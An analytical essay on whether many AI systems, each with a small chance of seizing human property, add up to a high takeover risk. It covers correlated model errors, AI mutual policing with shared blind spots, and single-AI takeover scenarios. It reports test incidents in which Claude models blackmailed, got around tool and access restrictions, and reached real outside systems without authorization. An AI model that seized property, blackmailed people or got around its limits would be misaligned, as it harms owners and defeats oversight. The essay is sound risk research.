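# Many AI Systems, Each with a Small Chance of Seizing Human Property: Cumulative Takeover Risk and Mutual Policing

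## The question and where it comes from

Expropriation means taking property from its owner without consent or fair payment. Some researchers worry that AI systems more capable than humans will one day take the land, companies and savings that people own, and perhaps kill or enslave the owners. Other writers think this is unlikely in a world with many AI systems, because those systems would also rely on secure ownership and would have a reason to stop a thief. A counterargument is that even a very small chance of theft by each system may add up to a large chance overall. Each additional AI might steal, but it might also help stop theft by others, so it is not obvious whether adding more systems raises or lowers the overall risk.

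Both arguments came up in a short exchange in February 2026 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast about research on catastrophic risks from AI. The guest on the episode, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, was Guive Assadi, a blogger and the chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. About an hour and forty minutes in, they discussed how the United States had treated the Cherokee. Assadi said that Thomas Jefferson's government pressed the tribe to adopt modern farming and give up the land it would then no longer need, and that Andrew Jackson's government later broke the deals and took the land. After that, he said, tribes further west had good reason not to negotiate.

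Filan concluded from this that property rights are hard to restore once someone breaks them. He then applied the point to AIs, which he said will be numerous and keep improving. Taking everything humans own may not be rational for any of them, but it "might seem a little bit rational", and perhaps each has a 0.5% chance of "any sort of expropriation". Assadi completed the thought by saying that once expropriation has started, there is less reason to hold back, and he called this "somewhat concerning". He then suggested that AIs might police each other because a seizure would undermine the whole system, and said the United States should have done the same with the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. Filan replied that the country would have had trouble policing Andrew Jackson. The conversation moved on to Jackson's motives, and neither speaker returned to the 0.5% estimate.

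Assadi's answer relies on mutual policing, which means AIs detecting, stopping or punishing seizures by other AIs. A seizure is a single act of expropriation, and an attempt is an AI's effort to carry one out, whether or not it succeeds. Takeover is the outcome in which AIs hold effective power and humans can no longer keep or recover what they owned. An AI that empties one pension fund has carried out a seizure, but there has been no takeover if a court can still order the money back and enforce the order.

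### The proposal under discussion

The conversation was about Assadi's blog post *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026. He means AIs whose goals persist from one situation to the next, and he excludes the models available at the time of the interview. Under his proposal, these AIs would have the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and hold land, shares or bonds as a person can. Humans could not own the AIs, but they could own almost anything else, including the companies that build them.

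Filan described the resulting world, and Assadi accepted the description. For some decades, AIs were better than humans at some things and worse at others, so they worked alongside people and became part of the human system of ownership. By 2100 or so, AIs do essentially all the work, and humans live off the returns on what they own. The humans have nothing to sell that AIs need and probably could not win a fight against them. Assadi thinks humans are protected because the AIs have savings too, and so have something to lose if ownership in general becomes insecure. He also claims that companies would work harder on alignment (getting an AI to want what its makers intend), since they could recover their training costs only from AIs willing to hand over part of their wages.

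In a related proposal, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue from game-theoretic models that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. According to Assadi, they assume that AIs will keep wanting to buy human labour. Assadi drops that assumption, which makes his version more ambitious, because AIs would then have to keep respecting human property even after they had no use for human work.

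Current law is far from either proposal. Salib says in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that, by default, AI systems are the property of whoever owns or makes them. Some American legislators want to put this into statute. A bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) would declare that an AI cannot own property, and Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington and South Carolina among the other states that have passed or considered laws against AI personhood. Among academics, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

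The legal position bears on the two arguments unequally. Small chances of a seizure add up whether or not AIs own anything. Mutual policing, at least in Assadi's form, needs AIs with holdings of their own to protect, and a legislature that forbids such holdings removes the motive he is counting on. (AIs might still guard property on behalf of human owners, but that is a different mechanism, and it depends on the AIs doing as their owners wish.)

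### From law-abiding robots to robots that enforce the law

The idea that law might protect humans better than shared values dates back to at least 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson published "Prefer Law To Values" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson had asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most seemed to want weak robots that were stupid, short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop a few days earlier, about two dozen experts had been happy to accept powerful robots, but most agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the big picture.

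Hanson compared choosing which robots to live with to choosing a country to move to. Someone who has to leave home looks for a place where they can prosper and need not fear for their life or livelihood. They do not choose by looking up the inhabitants' answers to a values survey. Hanson reasoned that while robots are roughly as capable as people, people should want robots that are productive and keep the peace. Once robots are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property.

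Hanson wrote that humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves. He urges people to create and preserve such a law, but gives little reason to think that robots far stronger than humans would keep applying it to them. A reader commented that the law would also have to prevent any one power from becoming dominant, which might work if robots are plentiful and compete with each other, but not otherwise.

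Later writers have tried to fill the gap. Assadi uses the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that humans fail to trade with ants mainly because the two cannot talk to each other, an obstacle that AIs and humans do not face. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. He based his case on the benefits to humans, separately from any concern for the AIs' welfare.

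Most of this work concerns why an AI would leave human property alone. The remark about policing is about AIs also stopping other AIs from taking that property. Arguments for restraint do not automatically extend to policing, because an AI that refrains from stealing gives up only what it could have stolen, while one that polices has to notice the attempt, spend resources and perhaps risk a fight over property that belongs to somebody else.

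### What a 0.5% chance could mean

Filan offered 0.5% as an illustration, with a "maybe", and nothing in the interview supports it over 0.05% or 5%. It is also unclear what the number measures, and the possible readings describe very different situations.

Filan did not say what period each AI's chance of making an attempt covers. Suppose there are twenty AIs, each with a 0.5% chance. If that chance covers an AI's whole existence, an average of 0.1 AIs will ever try. If it applies to each year and the same twenty AIs last a century, about eight of them will try at least once. If it applies to each AI in each generation, and there are twenty new AIs every two years, a century brings a thousand AIs, of which five on average make an attempt. The generational reading seems to fit best with Filan's remark that the AIs will keep getting better.

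The number of AIs is just as hard to define. Elsewhere in the interview, Assadi imagines millions of copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, each with a job and a bank account. If every copy is a separate AI with its own 0.5% chance, a million copies would make five thousand attempts on average. If the copies all reason alike and would reach the same decision, it may be more accurate to count them as one AI making one choice, with consequences a million times as large.

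It also matters whether the 0.5% is a chance of attempting or of succeeding. Filan spoke of an AI "doing" an expropriation, which sounds like success. A chance of success already accounts for policing, because it excludes the attempts that other AIs foil, so reducing it again for mutual policing would count the policing twice. Assadi's reply can apply if the 0.5% is a chance of attempting. For example, if other AIs stop 99 in every 100 attempts, the chance of success is one in 20,000.

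The probability also depends on how much is taken. "Any sort of expropriation" would include an AI that skims a few thousand dollars from a bank account. Human thieves do this daily without bringing down the property system, and some theft of this kind seems close to certain in a large AI economy. Total expropriation, in which humans lose everything, has a different probability, and Filan had just granted that it would not be rational for any AI. Assadi also distinguishes the two. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, and he regards this as "quite a different picture" from the one that worries people about AI.

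Filan's worry probably has the most force, and Assadi's answer gets a fair test, if each AI's small chance of seizing property means the chance that it attempts, in a given period, a seizure large enough to change how safe other AIs expect property to be. Anything smaller is ordinary crime. Counting only total expropriation would leave out the route Filan and Assadi were discussing, in which a partial seizure opens the way to worse ones.

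### The assumption that no single AI dominates

Both arguments assume several AIs of comparable power, none stronger than all the others combined. If one AI could defeat all the others, adding up the risk across many AIs would hardly matter, and nobody could police it. Filan's comment about Jackson describes the same problem, since Jackson broke the treaties while in charge of the government that should have enforced them.

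Assadi accepts the limit, writing that an AI that can kill the humans unaided and rapidly build all the technology it needs has no instrumental reason to leave anyone's property alone. Filan asked him how likely human extinction or slavery would be if the world adopted AI property rights. He settled on 5 to 10%, and perhaps double that if it did not. He thought the main source of the remaining risk was a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, outgrowing the rest of the world economy so quickly that it no longer depended on the others. He thought that one AI pulling ahead slowly, or twenty pulling ahead quickly at the same time, would be worse than many rising gradually, but not as bad as one AI rising fast.

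His blog post explains part of this. It uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of what happens when AI does the research that improves AI. In the model, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last and progress explodes; below 1 it fizzles out. Assadi thinks the odds are about even that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, though he calls the data extremely noisy. He puts the chance of a software-only explosion lower, at 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate all their new training data themselves.

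This is the same range Assadi gives for catastrophe as a whole. If most explosions end badly, they account for nearly all of his total, leaving very little for disasters in a world of many comparable AIs. Filan's 0.5% is a worry about that world, so Assadi's overall estimate does not answer it. The estimate seems to depend on the assumption that accumulated small chances contribute little, which is the point in dispute.

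Others doubt that a world of many comparable AIs will come about, or last. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough and use its head start to control the world. Even if there are several AIs, they might jointly build a single successor that represents all their goals, or fuse their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that a single dominant AI is certain. But a merger would leave no separate parties to police each other, and it could happen even after mutual policing had worked well for a long time.

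The argument also needs the "comparable" AIs to be somewhat unequal. Near the end of the interview, Assadi and Filan listed what the case for property rights assumes, including many levels of AI, continued progress that threatens to make each generation obsolete, and AIs with no particular hatred of humans. The levels matter because a middling AI that watches stronger ones rob humans can see that it may be next. But if the gaps grow too wide, the strongest AIs can ignore the others' fears. Nobody in the exchange said how large the gaps can be.

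### The questions that decide the matter

Given a world of several AIs in which none dominates, whether humans keep what they own depends on a chain of questions:

1. How quickly do small chances add up across many AIs and many periods?
2. Are the chances independent, or is one AI's attempt a sign that its copies and close relatives will try too?
3. Does a successful seizure make further seizures more likely, and by how much?
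4. Could other AIs notice an attempt and stop it in time?
5. Would they want to, when the AI that intervenes bears the cost and all the others share the benefit?
6. If AIs do defend the property system, would they defend what humans own, or only what AIs own?
7. How much could humans lose in ways that no AI would treat as a seizure at all?

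## How small chances add up across AIs and over time

If an AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, it has a 99.5% chance of making no attempt. Suppose the chances are independent, so that learning what one AI did tells an observer nothing about the others. The chance that two AIs both refrain is then 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99%, and each further AI multiplies the figure by 0.995 again. For *N* AIs that each have a chance *p*, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is whatever remains:

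1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 0.5%, the cumulative chance is about 9.5% for twenty AIs, 39% for a hundred, and 99.3% for a thousand. It reaches 50% at 139 AIs and 90% at 460.

Adding the chances together works only while the total is small. For twenty AIs the sum is 10%, which is close. For a hundred it is 50%, which is too high, because when several AIs make attempts, the sum counts that case several times. For a thousand it is 500%, which cannot be a probability but does mean that, on average, five of the AIs will make an attempt. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one attempt depends almost entirely on this average, *Np*. This is because 1 − p is then almost equal to e^(−p), where *e* is about 2.718, so the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). An average of five gives 99.3%, whether it comes from a thousand AIs at 0.5% or ten thousand at 0.05%.

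Since Filan's 0.5% was only an illustration, it is worth seeing what happens if the true figure is ten times smaller or larger.

| Number of AIs | Each has a 0.05% chance | Each has a 0.5% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.4% |
| 139 | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 460 | 21% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Nobody knows the number of AIs, or the chance that each one will seize human property, to within a factor of ten. The arithmetic is sound, but with inputs this uncertain it can give almost any answer.

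### When the AIs differ

Real AIs would not all have the same chance of making an attempt. The general formula multiplies together each AI's chance of refraining and subtracts the result from 1. For a given average, the cumulative chance is higher when the individual chances are unequal. If one AI in a hundred has a 50% chance and the other ninety-nine have none, the average is 0.5% and the cumulative chance is 50%, compared with 39% if all hundred have a 0.5% chance.

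Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the same formula to language models, with prompts in place of AIs. A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before users send it billions, so a harmful answer too rare to appear in testing can appear in use. The researchers estimated how likely each prompt was to make a model give dangerous information, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. For many prompts, the chance was below 1% but above zero. Much of the overall risk came from the few worst prompts, and the highest chance for any single prompt rose in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew.

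This regularity let them forecast from small samples. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method, which used only the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample, underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample underestimated it 72% of the time.

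These were prompts to chatbots, and AIs with savings and lasting goals may behave quite differently. But if the pattern carries over, a large population of AIs would include some more inclined to seize property than any in a small trial, and the trial's average would probably be too low.

### Constant and falling chances

The same reasoning applies over time. The per-period chance is the probability of an attempt in one stretch of time, given that there has been none before. If it stays constant, the cumulative chance climbs towards 100%, however small the per-period chance is. If twenty AIs each have a 0.5% chance per year, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is about 9.5% a year. The cumulative chance passes 50% in the seventh year and 90% in the twenty-third, and it reaches 99.3% after fifty years.

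The total chance depends heavily on how Filan's 0.5% figure is read. If it covers an AI's whole existence, the total is 9.5% when there are only ever twenty AIs, but 99.3% when new generations bring the number to a thousand.

The result can be very different if the chance falls over time. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that no attempt ever happens is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 0.81. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore about 19%, and nearly 17 points of that come from the first three periods.

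The cumulative chance of an attempt stays below 100% only if the sum of the per-period chances is finite. In this example, the sum 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%, and the cumulative chance can never be larger than the sum. If the sum grows without limit, an attempt is eventually certain, because the chance of avoiding one is at most *e*^(−sum), which shrinks to zero.

A chance can fall towards zero and still fail this condition. If it is 10% in the first period, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the cumulative chance passes 50% only after about 530 periods and 90% only after about five billion. Over the next century or two, the size of the early chances matters more than what happens in the limit.

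Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, modeled a yearly risk of war that starts at some probability and falls each year. Cutting the risk by the same proportion every year keeps the total chance of war over all time below 100%, whatever the starting point. If the proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, the total approaches 100%, because the yearly risk levels off above zero. For example, successive cuts of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on bring a 1% yearly chance down to only about 0.65%. AI safety work could plausibly follow this second pattern, with the easiest improvements coming first.

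### What could move the chance

Better training might make each new AI less inclined to steal, and Assadi argued on AXRP that paying AIs wages might encourage such training. Courts, auditors and payment systems might also get better at recognizing attempted seizures. And AIs would have more to lose as their savings grew.

There are also reasons to expect the chance to rise. A more capable AI is more likely to get away with a seizure, so the same goals could tempt it more. Goals may drift as AIs go on learning, or as one generation trains the next. The number of AIs may also grow. If it doubles every period while each AI's chance halves, the average number of attempts per period stays the same. Even if the number of AIs grows by only 10% a year, each AI's chance has to fall by more than 9% a year before that average starts to decline.

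Assadi's argument relies mainly on continued progress, because AIs that expect to become obsolete have a reason to protect the property of those who no longer work. This creates some tension within the argument, since progress also brings new kinds of AI, each with its own chance of behaving badly. The good record of older systems may be weak evidence of how the newest will behave.

Observing AIs could resolve some of this uncertainty, but slowly. It would take about 600 AI-years without an attempt (one AI-year is one AI watched for one year) to be 95% confident that an AI's yearly chance of trying to seize property is below 0.5%, assuming that the AIs' chances are independent and equal. By then, many of the AIs observed might be out of date. There is no record yet of how AIs behave under Assadi's proposal, because nobody has put it into effect.

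### The comparison with nuclear war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, has long used this reasoning to argue that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail. His Cold War essay *Nuclear War* compares deterrence to Russian roulette, with each small war or false alarm counting as a pull of the trigger. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. They can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone who plays with a six-chambered revolver, but they will still die if they keep playing.

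Hellman later tried to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war by ruling out figures that seemed too high or too low (Hellman and Cerf, 2021, *An existential discussion*). A risk of 10% a year looked too high because about sixty years had passed without a nuclear war. At that risk, the odds of avoiding one for so long were one in 400, according to Hellman (2022) in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A risk of 0.1% looked too low because it implied that deterrence would be expected to last about a thousand years, through ten or more crises as serious as the one over Cuba in 1962. That left an estimate of about 1%, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman calculated that this range gives a child with a life expectancy of 85 years a lifetime risk of between 25% and 92%, and that a yearly risk of 1% gives a lifetime risk of more than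 50%.

Critics have questioned both the figure and its use over long periods. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. It also described Hellman's way of narrowing the range as intuitive and little tested. In *Reflections*, a chapter in the same volume as *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Scouras distrusts projections of a decade or more and thinks the yearly risk will probably decline at some point.

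The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) makes a related objection, that human decisions are more like loaded dice than coin flips, because one outcome can change the odds of the next. For example, the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The article also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is only about 5%.

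Hellman accepts that the risk has varied, and estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk over 66 years. He treats the future risk as constant because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come. This is defensible because unevenness alone hardly changes the total. A 10% risk in one year out of every ten, with no risk in the others, adds up to 65% over a century, compared with 63% for a steady 1% a year.

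The cumulative risk of nuclear war will stay low only if the annual risk falls and stays down. That may happen, but in 2022 Hellman thought the war in Ukraine had sharply raised the annual risk, from the equivalent of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette every fifteen years to one every year. The critics are right that nuclear war is not a mathematical certainty, but they have not shown that the cumulative risk will be small.

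The estimate for AIs rests on less evidence than Hellman's, which drew on decades of history and a long list of near misses. Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to show how much near misses can reveal. Concorde had no fatal crash before July 2000, but its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal accident began in the same way. Small thefts by AIs, or attempts they abandon halfway, could similarly warn of larger seizures if someone notices and records them.

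### What the formula leaves out

It makes sense to ask about the chance of at least one nuclear war, since one could be catastrophic, but a single seizure of property may be far less serious. The formula gives the chance of at least one attempt or at least one success, depending on which *p* measures. If each of a thousand AIs has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, at least one attempt is almost certain, but if other AIs foil 99 in every 100 attempts, the chance that any succeeds is only 4.9%.

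The formula also leaves out size, so draining one pension fund counts as much as taking a country's farmland. Suppose one attempt in fifty leads to a takeover and the rest fail or stay small. The thousand AIs then have a 9.5% chance of causing a takeover. If one attempt in two leads to a takeover, the chance is 92%. Small chances can therefore make some attempt very likely, but the risk of takeover can still be low or high, depending on how often attempts lead to one.

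## Whether the chances are independent

The figure of 99.3% for a thousand AIs holds only if their chances are independent. AIs are correlated if an attempt by one is a sign that others will try too. If each of a thousand AIs has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, and nobody knows how those chances are related, the chance of at least one attempt could be anything from 0.5% to 100%. It is 0.5% if either all of them try or none does, and 100% if exactly five, chosen at random, always try.

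The average number of attempts is five in both cases. Correlation leaves that average alone and changes how the attempts bunch together.

### Why AIs may act alike

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If training gives the model a tendency to steal in some situation, every copy has that tendency. Copies still behave somewhat differently, because they receive different instructions and information and usually generate their words partly at random. A flaw in the model might therefore lead only some copies to steal.

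Models from different companies may share flaws too, because they learn from much the same text by similar methods. In tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Any developer that trains on the open internet will take in similar text. However, fixes can spread just as widely. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing in tests.

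A common trigger could also make AIs of quite different designs act on the same day. For example, a legislature might announce that it will confiscate all AI savings, or someone might publish a security hole in software that most banks use. Finally, AIs may know what the others are doing. They could agree to act together, or a copy could work out from its own reasoning what the other copies are likely to decide. (Whether one AI's success would tempt others that had no such plan is a separate matter.)

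### One flawed design

Suppose the thousand AIs are all copies of one design, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each copy has a 5% chance of making an attempt. If it is sound, no copy ever tries. Each AI's overall chance is still 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, but the chance of at least one attempt is now about 10%, the same as the chance that the design is flawed. This is because some attempt is practically certain if the design is flawed, since the chance that all thousand copies refrain is 0.95^1000. In that case there will be about fifty attempts on average, and nearly always between thirty and seventy.

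Real populations would probably fall between full independence and a single design. One possibility is ten designs with a hundred copies each, where each design has an independent 10% chance of the flaw. The table compares these cases. Its last column is based on the assumption that the other AIs can deal with at most nineteen attempts in one period.

| How the 1,000 AIs are related | Chance of at least one attempt | Average number of attempts, if there are any | Chance of twenty or more |
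|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.3% | 5 | about 1 in 3 million |
| Ten designs, 100 copies each | 65% | 8 | about 1.5% |
| One design | 10% | 50 | 10% |
| All decide as one | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.5% |

Correlation weakens Filan's argument because an attempt is no longer almost certain, and Assadi's because any attempts that do come may be too many for the other AIs to stop. Which effect matters more depends on how good the policing is. Humans would be much safer with a single design if AIs could not stop even one attempt, since the risk would be 10% instead of 99.3%, but much safer with a thousand independent ones if AIs could stop nineteen.

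Timing also matters. If fifty attempts are spread over a year rather than made in the same hour, the first is a warning. Before it, each copy has a 0.5% chance of trying. Afterwards, everyone knows that the design is flawed, and the chance for each remaining copy is 5%. A developer that owned the copies could then withdraw or retrain them all. Under Assadi's proposal, humans would not own the AIs, so it might be unlawful to switch off the other 999 copies because of what one had done. If a common trigger set off all the attempts at once, there would be no time for a recall in either case.

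If a hundred copies go through one period without an attempt, the chance that the design is flawed falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. One advantage of copies is that watching a few reveals a good deal about the rest. But the lack of attempts is good evidence only if the hundred copies have faced the situation in which the flaw appears. If the flaw makes an AI steal only when it could get away with a fortune, a trial in which no AI had that opportunity provides almost no evidence.

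Correlation within a generation gives little protection over a long time. On the reading of Filan's remark in which twenty new AIs appear every two years for a century, suppose each generation shares one design with a fresh 10% chance of the flaw. The chance of at least one attempt is only 6.4% per generation, but over fifty generations it reaches 96%, close to the 99.3% for a thousand independent AIs. The total stays low only if the generations are also correlated with each other, perhaps because each inherits most of its design, including any flaw, from the last.

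### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Treating flaws in the ten designs as independent may be too hopeful. Nobody has measured whether models from different developers share a willingness to steal, but researchers have measured how often these models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many right answers. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with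 13% at random. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Wrong answers can easily match more often than random guessing would predict, though, because some are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met will often choose the same one. Tempting answers cannot easily explain the extra agreement between models from one company, but they might explain some of the agreement between accurate models, which fail mainly on the hardest questions and perhaps on a few where the answer key is wrong.

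Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair. A score of 0 means that the two are no more alike than their accuracies imply, and a score of 1 means that they agree completely. The measure uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that both waver between the same options count as similar even if they end up choosing differently. But the expected agreement still treats all the wrong answers as equally tempting, so Goel and colleagues have not removed that difficulty.

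Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than seventy models a hundred open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected fifty answers to each request from every model. They described 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how close the lists were, with 1 as the closest. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, produced exactly the same one.

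As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that those pairs mostly answer unrelated requests, and that any two answers to the same request will be closer than that. Under a stricter comparison, much of the apparent similarity came from the shared request, but some remained. They left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This suggests that copies of one model with different jobs and owners would act less alike than copies with identical instructions.

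There is fairly good evidence that models from different developers are not independent, but much weaker evidence about how correlated they would be in something like theft. Two models may get the same chemistry fact wrong because they were trained on the same web page, but this is little evidence about whether they would both steal from a pension fund. The findings are more directly relevant to policing, because an AI that guards property has to judge whether a transaction is legitimate, and it can make the same mistake as the other AIs guarding that property.

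### Police with the same blind spots

Suppose ten AIs watch a payment system, and each misses one attempted theft in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one attempt in ten billion will get past all of them. If they all miss the same attempts, one in ten will get past them, and ten AIs protect the system no better than one.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how far real models are from independence. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed its top-ranked quarter of the applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75^20 of the applicants, or 0.3%, would have been rejected by all twenty. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by all twenty. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and the models were right to agree about them. Even so, the formula for independent chances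 would have underestimated the share rejected by every firm by a factor of about sixty.

Models are also lenient towards others that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. An AI guarding a bank might similarly accept a near-copy's reasons for moving somebody else's money too easily.

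A shared flaw could also make the policing AIs less likely to try to intervene. In the example with a single design, about fifty copies attempt a seizure. The other 950 have the same flaw and happened not to act on it, so they may not try hard to defend the owners. Requiring that AIs guarding property come from a different developer than the AIs they watch would probably help. But if developers' models share many of their mistakes, ten developers may provide only as much protection as two or three independent ones.

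### Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample

Before releasing a million copies of a model, a developer can test a few and try to predict what the million will do. Jones and colleagues designed a forecasting method for this kind of problem. They can estimate each prompt's risk by using the probabilities the model gives to the words of a particular harmful answer, or by running the prompt at least a hundred times and counting the harmful answers.

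The extrapolation from the riskiest prompts uses the statistics of extreme values. It assumes that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by about the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1% chance, the negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a chance of about 4.6% for the riskiest prompt in ten thousand, and once more gives about 13% for the riskiest in a hundred thousand. A developer that had tested only a thousand prompts could therefore expect that, once users had sent a hundred thousand, one of those prompts would produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

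Besides dangerous chemistry, the researchers tested the method on choices a little closer to seizing property. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do and how. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler curve-fitting method. When no system prompt in the sample made the bad option the likelier one, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the sample itself shows no sign of the problem.

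The experiment also shows that copies of one model can behave quite differently depending on their jobs. A flawed design might leave most copies harmless and make a few, in unusual jobs, very likely to act, rather than give every copy the same 5% chance.

The method has serious limits as a forecast of seizures. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they sampled, and they assume that the prompts in use will be of the same kind as those in the test. This last assumption is the most worrying for correlated AIs. If a banking collapse would set off thousands of attempts, and no prompt in the sample resembles a banking collapse, extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the sample will not predict those attempts.

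### Rare conduct in a very large number of runs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes uncommon and much milder behaviour. During tests and internal work, Claude models sometimes exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites when they should not have, or worked around a restriction on access to data. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, and so detects abnormal behaviour that a few runs would miss.

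The cases were not independent, because the models shared a trigger and a training method. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, several Claude models got around the same limit on their web tools in the same way, and many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. Anthropic is repairing or removing training environments that encouraged Claude to get around restrictions. Because Anthropic controlled all the models, it could also respond to all of them at once, and it cut off live internet access for every internal evaluation.

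Four earlier incidents were more serious, and they show how much a common trigger can raise a small chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The same partner built all four tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four, a rate of one in 120 million. An estimate based on the second rate would be more than two thousand times too low for the first group.

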